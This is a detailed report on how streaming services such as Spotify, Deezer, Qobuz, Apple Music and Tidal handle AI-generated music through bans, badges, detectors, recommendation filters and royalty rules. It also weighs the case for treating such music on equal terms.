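By August, Spotify was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. This figure isn't directly comparable to the similar number of generated tracks that Deezer and Tidal each receive, because one track can carry several credits and many of the credits may belong to songs that people mostly made themselves. Still, the total suggests that a fair number of musicians are willing to disclose their use of AI when it brings no penalty.

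### A badge for real artists

In April 2026, Spotify also introduced "Verified by Spotify", a green tick to show listeners which artist profiles its staff have reviewed. To qualify, an artist needs a steady audience, a clean record under Spotify's rules and signs that they are real, such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social media accounts. Spotify excluded profiles that appear mainly to represent AI-generated artists. Houghton adds that musicians who use AI as a tool can still qualify if they present themselves honestly.

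At launch, Spotify planned to verify more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. By October it had verified more than 300,000 artists, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

Listeners are more likely to wonder whether an artist is human when an unfamiliar act turns up in a playlist than when they look up a singer by name. The badge is least useful in that case, because a new musician with forty listeners will lack it just as a generated act will. Spotify warns that an artist without a badge may still receive one later.

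### A badge for invented artists

In August 2026, Spotify announced a second badge, "AI Persona", for the opposite case. Spotify said listeners had complained about finding an artist who seemed human and then learning that the person did not exist. Fortune (2026) traces the concern to The Velvet Sundown, whose creators shared AI-generated photographs of its imaginary members as its streams rose rapidly in 2025.

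Artists can declare a persona through Spotify for Artists, the tool they use to manage their profiles. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those whose audiences exceed a certain size. If its reviewers apply the badge, Spotify notifies the artist, who can appeal or make a declaration. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify made the decision. The badges were due to appear from mid-September, and by October Spotify had applied them to thousands of profiles.

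In *AI Persona Badging*, Spotify defines a persona more narrowly than the badge's name suggests, as an artist with a photorealistic AI-generated identity that listeners could mistake for a real person. The music may be entirely human-made, entirely AI-generated or a mixture. Someone who releases only Suno songs therefore gets no badge if they use a drawing of a fox or their own name and photograph.

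By default, Spotify also leaves artists badged as AI Personas out of its editorial playlists and automatic recommendations. Listeners can still search for and play their music, and those who follow a persona can receive its music in their recommendations again. Tidal could have restricted generated recordings in a similar way instead of banning them, though Spotify's restrictions apply to artists with invented identities.

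Spotify hopes that artists will declare personas voluntarily, but those who do immediately lose most recommendations, which gives others a reason not to. Artists who stay quiet keep their recommendations until Spotify's reviewers notice, which may take a long time for small acts because the reviews begin with larger ones. AI credits carry no such penalty, which may help explain why Spotify receives so many of them.

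### What Spotify deleted and what it only demoted

On October 20, 2026, Spotify published a progress report containing two large numbers, and several news outlets blurred them. Together with the figure from the year before, there are three counts to keep apart:

- In September 2025, Spotify said it had deleted more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months.
- In October 2026, it said it had deleted more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules, without giving a period.
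- In the same report, it said it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations during 2026 because it considered them spam or "slop", a dismissive word for low-effort content.

EconoTimes separates deletions from demotions most clearly, noting that Spotify had not necessarily deleted the 50 million. *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) also distinguishes the two. But the headline of *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) applies the phrase about AI to the deleted tracks. Spotify's September 2025 announcement does not support that reading. It called the 75 million tracks spam and noted that AI tools had spread rapidly during the same period, but it did not say that AI had made all or even most of them.

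In July, Spotify's head of artists, marketing and policy said that the company tags slop and spam and removes it "completely from recommendations", according to Tubefilter (2026). Spotify deletes a track only if it is "egregious spam", so most tagged tracks stay on the service.

The two totals of 75 million may well be the same figure. In July 2026, ten months after Spotify first published it, the executive was still using it for a 12-month period. Adding the totals to get 150 million deletions would be a mistake unless Spotify confirms that they cover different years.

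Nobody outside Spotify can say how many of the demoted tracks were AI-generated. According to EconoTimes, Spotify looks at metadata, upload patterns, listeners' reactions and outside AI detectors, which it acknowledges have limits. It revised the system over six months after studying the tracks that people ignored, rejected or skipped. An AI-generated song may therefore be more likely to be demoted, but Spotify has announced no rule that demotes songs just for being AI-generated. Houghton writes that Spotify excludes fully synthetic tracks from its editorial playlists, but in its own posts Spotify says only that it excludes AI Personas and low-effort content.

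Spotify has partly moved away from the equal treatment it promised in 2025. It still seems to accept AI-generated music and pay for it on the same terms as other music. Houghton reports that AI-generated tracks earn standard royalties on legitimate streams. But Spotify now openly favours human artists when it promotes music. In its August announcement, it said that it tunes its algorithms "to highlight authentic human artists".

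Without banning AI-generated music, Spotify had already deleted more than two and a half times as many tracks as Tidal expects to delete. Both totals probably include some of the same recordings. An uploader who floods both services could lose everything on Spotify for spamming and everything on Tidal for using AI.

### Licensed remixes

Spotify also plans to offer Premium subscribers a paid generative AI add-on that will let them make covers and remixes of existing songs. In 2026, Universal Music Group, the largest record company, agreed to license both recordings and compositions for the tool. Kobalt, a music publisher, followed with an agreement covering its songwriters. Spotify still described the tool as upcoming when it announced the Kobalt deal.

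Only work by participating artists and songwriters will be available, and they will receive a share of the income. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, defended this approach in WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* He compared the present situation to "the Wild West", where people make new versions of existing songs and artists can lose control of their work.

The tool fits Spotify's impersonation policy, which prohibits cloning a singer's voice unless the singer has agreed. The plan also gives Spotify a commercial interest in allowing AI-generated music, since it would be awkward to refuse such recordings on principle while hoping to charge people for making them.

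### Spotify's case against a ban

The best argument for Spotify's approach is that it targets bots, mass uploads and stolen identities, which hurt musicians whether or not AI is involved. A ban on wholly AI-generated recordings doesn't stop spammers who use recordings made by people, and it removes an album that someone spent weeks generating and described truthfully. If Spotify's rules work, they stop those spammers without removing that album.

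Spotify also sees value in letting more people make music. Its co-president Gustav Söderström said on a podcast in 2025 that AI was "amplifying creativity" and required even less physical skill than a piano, MusicRadar reports. Spotify can address Tidal's complaint about buried artists through its recommendations. If 50 million tracks no longer appear there, they compete much less with musicians for attention, but listeners can still search for them.

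But "slop" is much vaguer than Tidal's test, "wholly AI-generated", which has a factual answer even if a detector sometimes gets it wrong. Spotify decides in private whether a song is low-effort, which is partly a matter of taste. It promised notice and an appeal to artists it labels as AI Personas, but the reports on the October figures don't mention either for the people behind the 50 million demoted tracks. Without notice, a musician whose songs vanished from recommendations might assume that listeners didn't like them.

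Spotify's approach also leaves listeners poorly informed about the music itself. Some people object to AI-generated songs even when a real person uploads them openly and breaks no rules. They may object to how the models were trained, or care whether a person sang. Apple's label is meant for these listeners, but Spotify cannot reliably help them as long as its AI credits are optional.

### The three policies compared

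If a man generates a song by typing a prompt into Suno and releases it under his own name and photograph, Tidal will refuse it from December 9. Apple Music will accept it but require his distributor to tag it. Spotify will accept it without a badge because he is a real person, and listeners will learn about the AI only if he discloses it in the credits and they open them.

Suppose a woman writes, plays and sings all her music without AI but uses a realistic AI-generated portrait to hide her identity. Tidal's ban doesn't affect her. Apple requires at most an artwork tag, and only if the portrait is on the cover. Spotify can give her an AI Persona badge and stop recommending her songs to people who don't follow her.

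Tidal and Apple both consider how music was made, but Apple only informs listeners, while Tidal acts on that information. Spotify mainly considers whether the uploader is behaving honestly. The table shows how each service treats a fully AI-generated recording, using Tidal's rules from December 9.

| | Tidal | Apple Music | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the track accepted? | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is egregious spam or imitates a voice without permission |
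| Is it labelled? | Tidal has labelled detected tracks since July and will now remove them | The supplier must tag it; Apple has promised listeners a "Made With AI" label by the end of 2026 | No label for the whole track; optional AI credits for each role, and a badge if the artist is an AI Persona |
| Is it recommended? | No | Apple has announced no restriction | Yes, unless Spotify considers it spam or slop, or it comes from an AI Persona whom the listener does not follow |
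| Is it paid? | No, since July | Apparently yes; Apple has announced no exception | Yes, for legitimate streams |
| Who decides that it is AI? | The supplier, through metadata, or Tidal, through its detector | The record company or distributor | The artist, for AI credits; Spotify also uses outside detectors as one signal when it filters recommendations |

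## How Deezer and Qobuz detect AI-generated music and stop recommending it

Deezer and Qobuz, two streaming services based in Paris, analyse the audio to detect AI-generated music, whereas Apple depends on suppliers to disclose AI and Spotify depends mostly on artists. Both services label recordings they judge to be wholly AI-generated, stop recommending them and refuse to pay for streams that look fraudulent. They keep most of these recordings in the catalogue, where subscribers can still play them.

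### Deezer's rules since 2025

Deezer launched its detector on January 24, 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said the company would exclude these tracks from both algorithmic and editorial recommendations. He still thought AI could benefit music creators and listeners.

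Deezer's detector looks for traces that generators leave in the audio, and the company has applied for patents on two methods of finding them. The detector can recognise the output of Suno, Udio and other popular generators, and Deezer can add others given enough examples. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team spent two and a half years developing the tool. The team has acknowledged that people can get around it. Moussallam concluded that much of the generated music was essentially spam, after his team had first wondered whether it was a new niche genre or a sign that young people's tastes were changing.

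In June 2025 Deezer began to label albums that contained AI-generated tracks. The label read "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence" and didn't identify the tracks. Some users on the Deezer Community (2025) forum welcomed the label, and others asked Deezer to remove the music. A year later Deezer (2026) released a free tool that checks playlists from all the major streaming services for AI-generated tracks.

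The newest measure is a switch that will hide fully AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from search results. Wendel (2026) announced it for Deezer on October 13 in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* and promised it before the end of the year. Subscribers will have to turn it on. Everyone else will still find the music in searches, though Deezer will not recommend it to them.

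### Uploads kept rising

Deezer has regularly published the number of fully AI-generated tracks it receives. The table draws on its releases, beginning with Deezer (2025), and on press reports such as TechCentral.ie's *Deezer says more than 18% of new content is AI-generated* (2025) and Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). The fourth column is inferred from the second and third.

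| Date | Wholly AI-generated tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2025 | More than 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | TechCentral.ie |
| September 2025 | More than 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
| January 2026 | More than 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
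| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | The Fader |
| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Not given | – | Boles |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days | – | Wendel |

Deliveries of AI-generated tracks to Deezer grew about ninefold in a year and a half. Other deliveries stayed near 90,000 a day, apart from a dip in September 2025 that may be due to rounding. The AI-generated tracks therefore added to the usual supply rather than replacing it. The daily count of AI-generated tracks has barely changed since June, so growth may have slowed, or Deezer may be repeating a round number.

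Qobuz receives a similar mix. According to Schäfer's *Künstliche Musik*, it received about 69,000 AI-generated tracks a day in September 2026, or 40.4% of deliveries.

Keeping the tracks out of recommendations did not stop people from uploading them to Deezer. Uploads might have grown faster without the policy, though Deezer, like Tidal, has little influence over people who send their songs to every large service at once.

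### Whether Deezer pays for AI-generated tracks

Sources differ on whether Deezer withholds royalties from all AI-generated songs. Lindsey Gamble's *Deezer Becomes First Music Streaming Platform to Label Fully AI-Generated Music* stated that Deezer would filter AI-generated songs out of royalty payments. In Deezer's October announcement, however, Wendel wrote that the company withholds royalties from streams when it detects manipulation "of any kind". The announcement also listed demonetising AI-generated content among "potential future actions", which implies that Deezer was not yet doing so.

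A wholly AI-generated track on Deezer can still earn money from real listeners, whereas Tidal has paid nothing for such tracks since July. In 2025, Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of these tracks to be fraudulent. At that rate, if a track got 1,000 streams in a month, Deezer would attribute 850 to bots and pay for the other 150. The high rate of fraud may be why some reporters thought Deezer had stopped paying for these tracks entirely.

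Lanternier told Reuters in late 2025 that paying differently for AI-generated music would be a "massive change" and hard to carry out, according to a summary by LexisNexis. Tidal made that change the following summer. Deezer may face different contracts, but Tidal's experience suggests that the obstacles can be overcome, at least by a small service.

### Qobuz's charter and its practice

Qobuz sells downloads as well as subscriptions, and its editors choose its playlists and featured albums by hand. It set out its principles on AI in its *AI Charter*, whose first version is dated January 2026. Qobuz supports AI as a tool for mixing, mastering or help with composition when it serves "an authentic artistic process". It opposes music that is industrially produced without human creative input and "designed to saturate catalogs or defraud royalty systems".

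This distinction depends partly on motive. Someone who generates one song for a friend's wedding and uploads it openly has neither saturated a catalogue nor defrauded anyone. But the charter also lists contract clauses that bar suppliers from delivering any fully AI-generated content, whatever the motive.

On February 26, Qobuz (2026) announced its own detector, which would scan new releases and the existing catalogue and tag music that was 100% AI-generated. The announcement was unclear about whether this music would stay on the service. Qobuz promised visible tags in the coming months, but also wrote that "AI-generated content is removed upon detection", which would make the tags unnecessary.

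When the tags went live on September 24, Qobuz said that it removes content associated with fraud from the catalogue. It had also removed from search four million AI-generated tracks that nobody had played. Other wholly AI-generated music stays searchable with a tag. Schäfer describes the removal from search as applying to identified tracks in general, but Qobuz's figure covers only albums nobody had played. Nialler9, a music site, had earlier taken the charter's "zero-tolerance policy" to mean that Qobuz would remove AI-generated releases whenever it identified them, which Qobuz's later practice does not support.

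The charter doesn't undermine Tidal's claim to be first. Qobuz had a rule against delivering wholly AI-generated music ten months before Tidal did, at least on paper, but it did not delete the music that arrived anyway. According to Schäfer, Qobuz was still planning the contract clauses in September.

### Why they stop short of deletion

Neither company has made a detailed case against deleting AI-generated music, though both have given reasons for caution. In the October announcement, Wendel wrote that any decision to remove or demonetise content would need "careful consideration", but did not say what Deezer had to consider. Lanternier said in the same announcement that Deezer believed in "transparency and choice". Subscribers can choose to hide generated music or keep listening to it.

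In July Lanternier was also confident that Deezer's approach was working. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-generated music. If he believes that, he has little reason to go further. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, which gives it no obvious reason to prefer filtering tracks to deleting them, because a service that deletes tracks needs a detector just as much.

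Qobuz is more open about the limits of the technology. In its charter, it admitted that no reliable solution exists "to identify all AI content with certainty", especially when people did part of the work. This is a good reason not to delete a track just because a detector flags it. In February, Qobuz said it may also look at other signals when it considers removing a suspected fraud. Georges Fornay, its deputy chief executive, argued in September that listeners need clear information about the music they hear so that they can "make informed choices". This is another reason not to delete tracks, since listeners can't choose music that is no longer on the service.

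These reasons also allow Deezer and Qobuz to change their policies. Deezer has kept open the option of removing AI-generated music, and Qobuz calls its charter "a living document". Tidal's editor-in-chief used the same phrase in June, five months before the ban.

### What deletion adds

From July to November, Tidal's policy was similar to Deezer's, but stricter about royalties and looser about recommendations. If Tidal had adopted Deezer's rule on recommendations and kept its own on royalties, AI-generated tracks would have lost most of their income and exposure but stayed in the catalogue.

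A service can remove tracks from every subscriber's search results without deleting them, as Qobuz has done with its four million unplayed tracks. Hiding unplayed tracks also fits Tidal's argument better than the ban does. Andersen defended the ban by saying that 96% of the banned tracks get no plays, but Tidal could have hidden those and kept the 4% that somebody had played.

The ban probably saves Tidal little on storage. If each track takes up 20 megabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping one copy of all 29 million tracks would cost about $12,000 a month. Tidal may keep several copies in different formats, which could multiply the bill, and it also pays to process and index each delivery. But it must still analyse every new track to know which ones to reject.

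Deleting AI-generated songs does more against impersonation than labelling them or not recommending them. If a generated song under a real singer's name stays in the catalogue, it may still appear on the singer's page, and fans who see an AI label might assume the singer approved it. Deezer and Qobuz can remove the song once they know it is an impersonation, whereas Tidal only has to establish that it is wholly AI-generated. Tidal's ban doesn't help when the impostor is a human singer or uses AI for only part of the recording.

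Tidal's new rule for distributors does not require deletion either, since a service could forbid new deliveries of generated tracks and keep those already in its catalogue. Qobuz's experience suggests that a written rule alone achieves little, because tens of thousands of generated tracks were still arriving each day eight months after it wrote the charter. That evidence is weak, however, if most of its contracts did not yet include the clauses.

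A filter doesn't let a service make promises about its whole catalogue. Morales (2026), in *Tidal to ban AI-generated music and remove more than 27 million tracks*, quotes Tidal's assurance to musicians that their work won't be buried "under tracks no one asked for" or copied by an impostor. Deezer can promise not to promote generated music, and will soon be able to promise to hide it on request, but it can't tell people who object to the music on principle that their subscription supports a service that refuses to carry it. A good filter works nearly as well as a ban for subscribers who only want to avoid hearing generated music.

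### What deletion takes away

People who like a wholly AI-generated song will no longer be able to play it on Tidal, but on Deezer they can still search for it and keep it in their playlists. The ban may affect more people than the low number of plays suggests. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% had at least one wholly AI-generated track in their playlists. Many of them probably didn't know, and some would be glad to see the track removed. Others chose the song because they enjoyed it, and may not care how it was made.

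Deletion also makes mistakes harder to repair. If Deezer's detector wrongly flags a folk singer's album, Deezer mislabels it and stops recommending it, but her fans can still play it and Deezer still pays her for their streams. To correct the error, Deezer only has to remove the label. If Tidal deletes the album, she earns nothing there until Tidal restores it or her distributor delivers it again, and she may lose her place in listeners' playlists.

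Filtering mistakes do more harm to newcomers. Musicians with no audience depend on recommendations and search, so if a service wrongly hides their first single from both, hardly anyone will hear it. They may not notice the mistake, because the song is still on the service, whereas a deleted song would be visibly missing.

Services may also reclassify tracks they have already checked. Deezer had tagged 13.4 million generated tracks by late January 2026 and had excluded more than 42 million from recommendations by August. Even if 90,000 new ones arrived every day, they would account for only about 19 million of the increase over those seven months, leaving more than 9 million unexplained. Deezer may have counted differently, or an improved detector may have found older tracks that it had missed. If later versions can reclassify millions of tracks as AI-generated, they may also clear some that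 earlier versions wrongly flagged. Deezer could then recommend those tracks again, but Tidal would first have to get back any it had deleted.

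## The case for admitting fully AI-generated music on equal terms

Deezer, Qobuz and Tidal have different policies on wholly AI-generated recordings, but all three treat them worse than other music. Some people who make music with AI think streaming services should instead accept, recommend and pay for all recordings on the same terms, however they were made, and act only against uploaders who cheat.

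Few have made this case in response to the ban itself. Neither Suno nor Udio appears to have commented publicly. Boles criticised the ban on the day Tidal announced it, but objected to the lack of an appeals process, not to the principle. The most detailed objections date from the summer, when Tidal announced the end of royalties for fully AI-generated music. They come from readers of an AI music newsletter, in comments on Zinstrel's *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties* (2026).

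The newsletter's editor had no general objection to Tidal's crackdown, but asked why Tidal also stopped fans from tipping musicians whose tracks carried the AI label. Fans pay tips themselves, so tipping takes nothing from the royalty pool.

### Drum machines, samplers and synthesizers

When the large record companies sued Suno over its training data in 2024, its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, compared the lawsuit to the industry's earlier resistance to sampling, drum machines, remixes, MP3s and streaming, according to The Decoder's *AI music startup Suno fights back against lawsuit*. One of Zinstrel's readers wrote that classifying music by the tools used is "lazy and shortsighted" and that a ban on synthesizers would be "clearly silly", but accepted Tidal's right to decide what it sells.

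Session Partner, a music-generating program of the late 1980s and early 1990s, is a closer precedent than the synthesizer. The former head of the company behind it described the program in a comment on Zinstrel's *What If We’re Wrong About Suno?* (2026). According to the comment, it generated tracks from randomness and weights that people set, and stored them as MIDI, a format that tells an instrument which notes to play. The commenter wrote that parts of its output later appeared in well-known songs on the radio and that "nobody demanded a label", but did not name the songs.

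The usual answer is that a drum machine supplies one part and someone still has to write and perform the rest of the song, whereas Suno can supply all of it. Most of these precedents therefore support accepting AI-assisted music, which Tidal already does. Even Session Partner produced only notes, which became parts of other people's songs, and it was not trained on anyone's recordings. Sampling is an awkward precedent for Suno because musicians generally need permission to release a track that contains a sample.

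In *Can Songwriters Survive the Suno Tsunami?*, Strachan grants that technology and sampling are nothing new in music. But Strachan, a songwriter, spent late nights and thousands of dollars on the work because the law promised exclusive rights in return.

The history of earlier music technology, such as the drum machine, is a good answer to people who call AI-generated music inauthentic. It is less useful against Andersen's complaint, which is mainly about volume, because no drum machine let one person release 60,000 tracks for less than $1,200.

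### Choosing and revising

Another of Zinstrel's readers described making records almost entirely from generated sound. The reader generates many outputs, cuts fragments from them, layers and rearranges the fragments, mixes the result and sometimes runs parts of it through the generator again. The reader argues that even if every fragment comes from AI, the finished record can still be the result of "taste, selection, arrangement, production labor". A producer who builds a track from other people's samples does something similar, and most listeners would call that producer a musician.

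Tidal counts a recording as wholly AI-generated if every component came from generative AI, so it might ban this record despite a month of editing. Many creators would object to that label. According to a Sonic Intelligence Academy report cited by Zinstrel, only 19% of "serious charted" AI music creators classify their work as fully AI-generated, while the rest call it AI-assisted or hybrid. However, these creators classified their own work, and they are probably more dedicated than the typical person who submits generated tracks to Tidal.

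Critics can reply that a Suno user is more like a client than a composer. Someone who commissions a wedding song may give detailed instructions and reject three drafts, but that doesn't make them its composer. The comparison works well for a person who types one sentence and uploads the result. It doesn't work for the maker who spends a month cutting up fragments, because clients rarely assemble the final recording themselves. (Whether such work makes someone an author in copyright law is a separate question.)

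Tidal would struggle to treat these two people differently, because nobody can reliably hear how long someone worked on a recording. Equal treatment would admit both, while the ban may exclude both. Tidal could let makers submit their project files on appeal to show their editing, but its staff would have to examine the files.

### People who cannot sing, play or pay for a studio

Shulman (2026), in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, predicts that new technology will let "far more people" experience the joy of making music. In the Associated Press report *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (WBUR, 2026), Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at the Berklee College of Music, says AI makes music "more accessible to people who want to make music". More than 100 million people have used Suno, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI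 music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Its cheaper paid plan costs $8 to $10 a month, less than most recording studios charge for an hour.

Tidal's ban doesn't stop any of these people from making music. Shulman's own examples are a lullaby for a child, a song for a partner and a recording that preserves a memory, and he notes that such songs may never be released publicly. People who want an audience can also find one elsewhere. Zinstrel describes daily online listening parties, with thousands of participants in all, where most of the music plays on Suno. The argument about access is therefore a better defence of Suno than of a right to appear on Tidal. It is strongest for someone who can write songs but can't sing them, and who wants strangers to hear them beside everyone else's.

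Equal terms would also mean equal pay, which many musicians consider unfair. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) points out that publishers of AI-generated music can earn the same revenue as human artists at a fraction of the production cost. If a stream pays half a cent, a singer who spends $2,000 recording a song needs 400,000 streams to recover the money. A Suno subscriber who pays $10 for 20 downloads spends 50 cents per song and needs only 100 streams.

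Streaming services have never paid according to what a recording cost to make. A singer with one guitar earns as much per stream as an orchestra. The lower cost of making generated music explains why musicians fear the competition, but it can't justify excluding that music unless services are also willing to penalise other cheap recordings.

### Rules against spam and impersonation

If the harm comes from bots, mass uploads and stolen names, a service can forbid those directly, as Spotify does. Tidal's July rules already prohibited impersonation, so the company didn't need a ban to act against impostors.

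Suno has also tried to limit abuse. Shulman distinguishes personal songs from "using generative technology to mass export content", and says that it isn't Suno's role to decide what has artistic value. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* sets out the limits that took effect on September 3, 2026:

- Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only, so they can't put those songs on streaming services.
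- Pro subscribers get 20 downloads a month.
- Premier subscribers, who pay $24 to $30, get 60 a month, plus unlimited downloads of work they make in Suno Studio, the company's editing program.

Paying users can buy more. Suno also promised watermarks and fingerprints, which would help streaming services identify its songs.

Under the ordinary Premier limit, downloading 60,000 songs would take 1,000 months of subscriptions and cost at least $24,000. That should discourage most spammers, unless they can export the same songs through Suno Studio.

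So far the caps have had no obvious effect on Tidal. Over a 90-day period, 43% of deliveries were wholly AI-generated, and the caps applied for all but about the first week. The November 6 peak came two months after they began. Deezer's daily count of AI-generated tracks also hardly changed between June and October. Uploaders may still have been uploading songs they had downloaded earlier, and the numbers might have risen without the caps. But anyone who says that rules about conduct are enough has to explain why deliveries stayed so high.

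Tidal could limit how many tracks anyone may deliver in a month, whether or not they use AI. This would address volume directly without affecting someone who spent weeks on one generated album. But it would be easy to evade, since a spammer could open accounts with several distributors and Tidal usually doesn't know who the uploader is.

Rules about conduct also don't help people who object to the music itself. Lee (2026), in *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, calls fully AI-generated music an abomination and describes finding it in an algorithmic playlist as a "deeply violating experience". The music would still have offended him if it had come from an honest uploader who used no bots. But a label and a working filter would address most of that complaint without a ban.

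### What the record companies have licensed

Many musicians object to AI-generated music because of how companies trained the models. Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, told the Associated Press that the AI music economy depends on musicians' intellectual property "without transparency, consent, or payment". Since October 2025, several of the companies that own this property have agreed to license it.

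Universal came first, settling its lawsuit against Udio and licensing a new service. Udio's users will be able to make songs in the style of artists who have opted in but won't be able to take the songs elsewhere. Executives call this a "walled garden". Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, defended it in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*, saying most rightsholders and artists need a "highly controlled ecosystem" to feel comfortable. Udio disabled downloads after the settlement, and many frustrated users left.

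Warner made a similar agreement with Udio but gave Suno more freedom. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Suno would replace its models with licensed ones and keep downloads for paying users, with caps. Those users can put their songs on streaming services, except for remixes of other users' songs, which Suno restricts to non-commercial use.

| Agreement | Announced | What it covers | May songs leave the service? |
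|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Songs in the style of artists who opt in | No |
| Warner and Udio | November 2025 | The same new service | No |
| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Warner music for training new models | Yes, within download limits |
| Merlin, Kobalt and Believe with Udio | By May 2026 | Licences for Udio | No, on the new service |
| BMG and Suno | August 2026 | BMG music for the new models, with payment for training | Yes, under Suno's general rules |
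| Believe and Suno | September 2026 | Music by participating Believe and TuneCore artists | Yes, under Suno's general rules |

Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, had blocked songs made with Suno as recently as April. Universal was still suing Suno in August, and Sony was suing both companies.

Universal objects to Suno mainly because users can take the songs to other platforms. In Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*, Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, argues that users who export such songs "compete with the artist on other platforms". Universal can therefore license AI-generated music and still agree with Tidal that it doesn't belong on ordinary streaming services. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, replies that streaming would not exist "if we had tried to lock music into closed systems". The Udio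 agreements don't support equal treatment on streaming services, but Warner's agreement with Suno does, because Warner accepted that users would release the songs.

### How far licences answer the objection about training

In September 2026 Suno launched its v6 models, which it trained on licensed Warner music and data from its own users. Suno shares revenue with rightsholders on undisclosed terms. In Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, presents this as the start of a growing source of income for artists and songwriters. The objection that nobody paid the musicians whose work trained the model therefore applies much less to a v6 song than to one from 2024.

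Tidal recognised the distinction between licensed and unlicensed models in June, when it acknowledged a debate about royalties for music from properly licensed models. Suno released its licensed models less than three months later, and Tidal then banned their output along with all other fully AI-generated music.

The licences leave several problems unsolved. Suno told Axios that v6 also uses technical lessons and user preference data from its earlier models, so it still benefits from the unlicensed training. A record company's permission is also different from an artist's. Kyncl promised artists a choice about the use of their music in AI-generated songs, but AI Musicpreneur (2026) quotes the attorney Jason Boyarski as saying that some record companies believe they "technically don't need special approvals to train". Merritt worries that the deals leave out independent musicians, and nearly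 1,300 creators have joined one lawsuit against Suno and Udio. New licences also don't settle claims about the old models. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a case against Suno there in 2026, though an appeal is expected.

Most of the music Tidal plans to delete is also too old to benefit. At 85,000 tracks a day, about 6.5 million generated tracks reached Tidal between v6's launch and the ban's announcement. Even if v6 had made all of them, at least three quarters of the 27 million tagged tracks would have come from earlier models or other companies' programs.

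For new songs, the licences address much of Merritt's objection but little of Andersen's, because a licensed model can produce unwanted songs as quickly as an unlicensed one.

### Acts with real listeners

Andersen's argument is weakest for acts that people listen to, such as The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust. In June 2026, 404 Media reported millions of Spotify plays for these acts but didn't say over what period, so the figures don't show how many people were still listening by then. They also don't show how many listeners knew that AI had made the music.

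The two acts differ in how honest they were on Tidal. Breaking Rust's biography there described its songs as AI-generated country music. The Velvet Sundown, whose members are imaginary, had no biography there. Its own website jokingly described the band as "engineered to fill playlists, avoid royalties", and included the questions "Is it art? Is it a loophole?" Tidal's rule treats both acts the same, whereas a rule about conduct could require The Velvet Sundown to identify itself and leave Breaking Rust alone.

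Solomon Ray is a better case for equal treatment, because his creator has spoken openly about him. Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a rapper from Mississippi, downloaded Suno in October 2025 and within days created Ray, a fictional gospel singer. He uses ChatGPT for the lyrics, Suno for the songs and other AI tools for the artwork and videos. The Associated Press reports that the music has topped a Billboard chart. Townsend calls Ray an extension of himself, and nothing in its report suggests that he used bots or borrowed another singer's name.

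Tidal could still refuse Ray's songs because it prefers music by people, as Bandcamp does, but it couldn't say that nobody wants to hear them. Townsend himself understands why other singers might want Ray kept out. He said Ray "doesn't get sick" and "can work faster than I can work".

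## Where AI assistance ends and full generation begins

Townsend makes Solomon Ray's songs with ChatGPT and Suno, so almost any rule against AI-generated music would cover them. Other recordings are harder to classify, such as a singer's own voice over a backing track from Suno, or a band's performance of a tune that Suno generated.

Houghton writes that Tidal has drawn a "bright line", and gives mixing and stem separation (splitting a finished recording into its parts) as examples of the AI assistance that Tidal still allows. But many uses of AI fall between those technical jobs and a song made entirely by Suno, and Tidal has described its line differently at different times.

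### Tidal's definition since June

In its June 29 policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music*, Tidal began by defining AI-generated music broadly, as music "wholly or substantially generated by generative artificial intelligence". It said it was responding to the rapid spread of "text-prompted AI music generation", the kind done by programs like Suno. But it applied the AI label and the loss of royalties only to wholly AI-generated music.

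By the next day, Tidal's support page defined AI-generated music more narrowly, as music that is "wholly generated" with generative AI. Tidal said there that it would act on substantially AI-generated content later. The narrower definition made no difference to labels or royalties, but it may have affected the rule against AI-generated music that exploits someone's name or likeness. That rule covers a song in which a real band plays behind a cloned voice if the broad definition applies. Under the narrow one, the song doesn't count as AI-generated, though Tidal could presumably still remove it for impersonation.

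By "wholly", as Tidal told 404 Media, it means that generative AI made every component of the track.

By August 9, Tidal had revised the support page again to define AI-generated "recordings" instead of "music" and to say that it would take no action on AI-generated compositions. It also answered a new question about tracks that are "99% AI-generated (or less)". Tidal acknowledged that some partially AI-generated content might remain unlabelled and said that its policy might change as technology advances.

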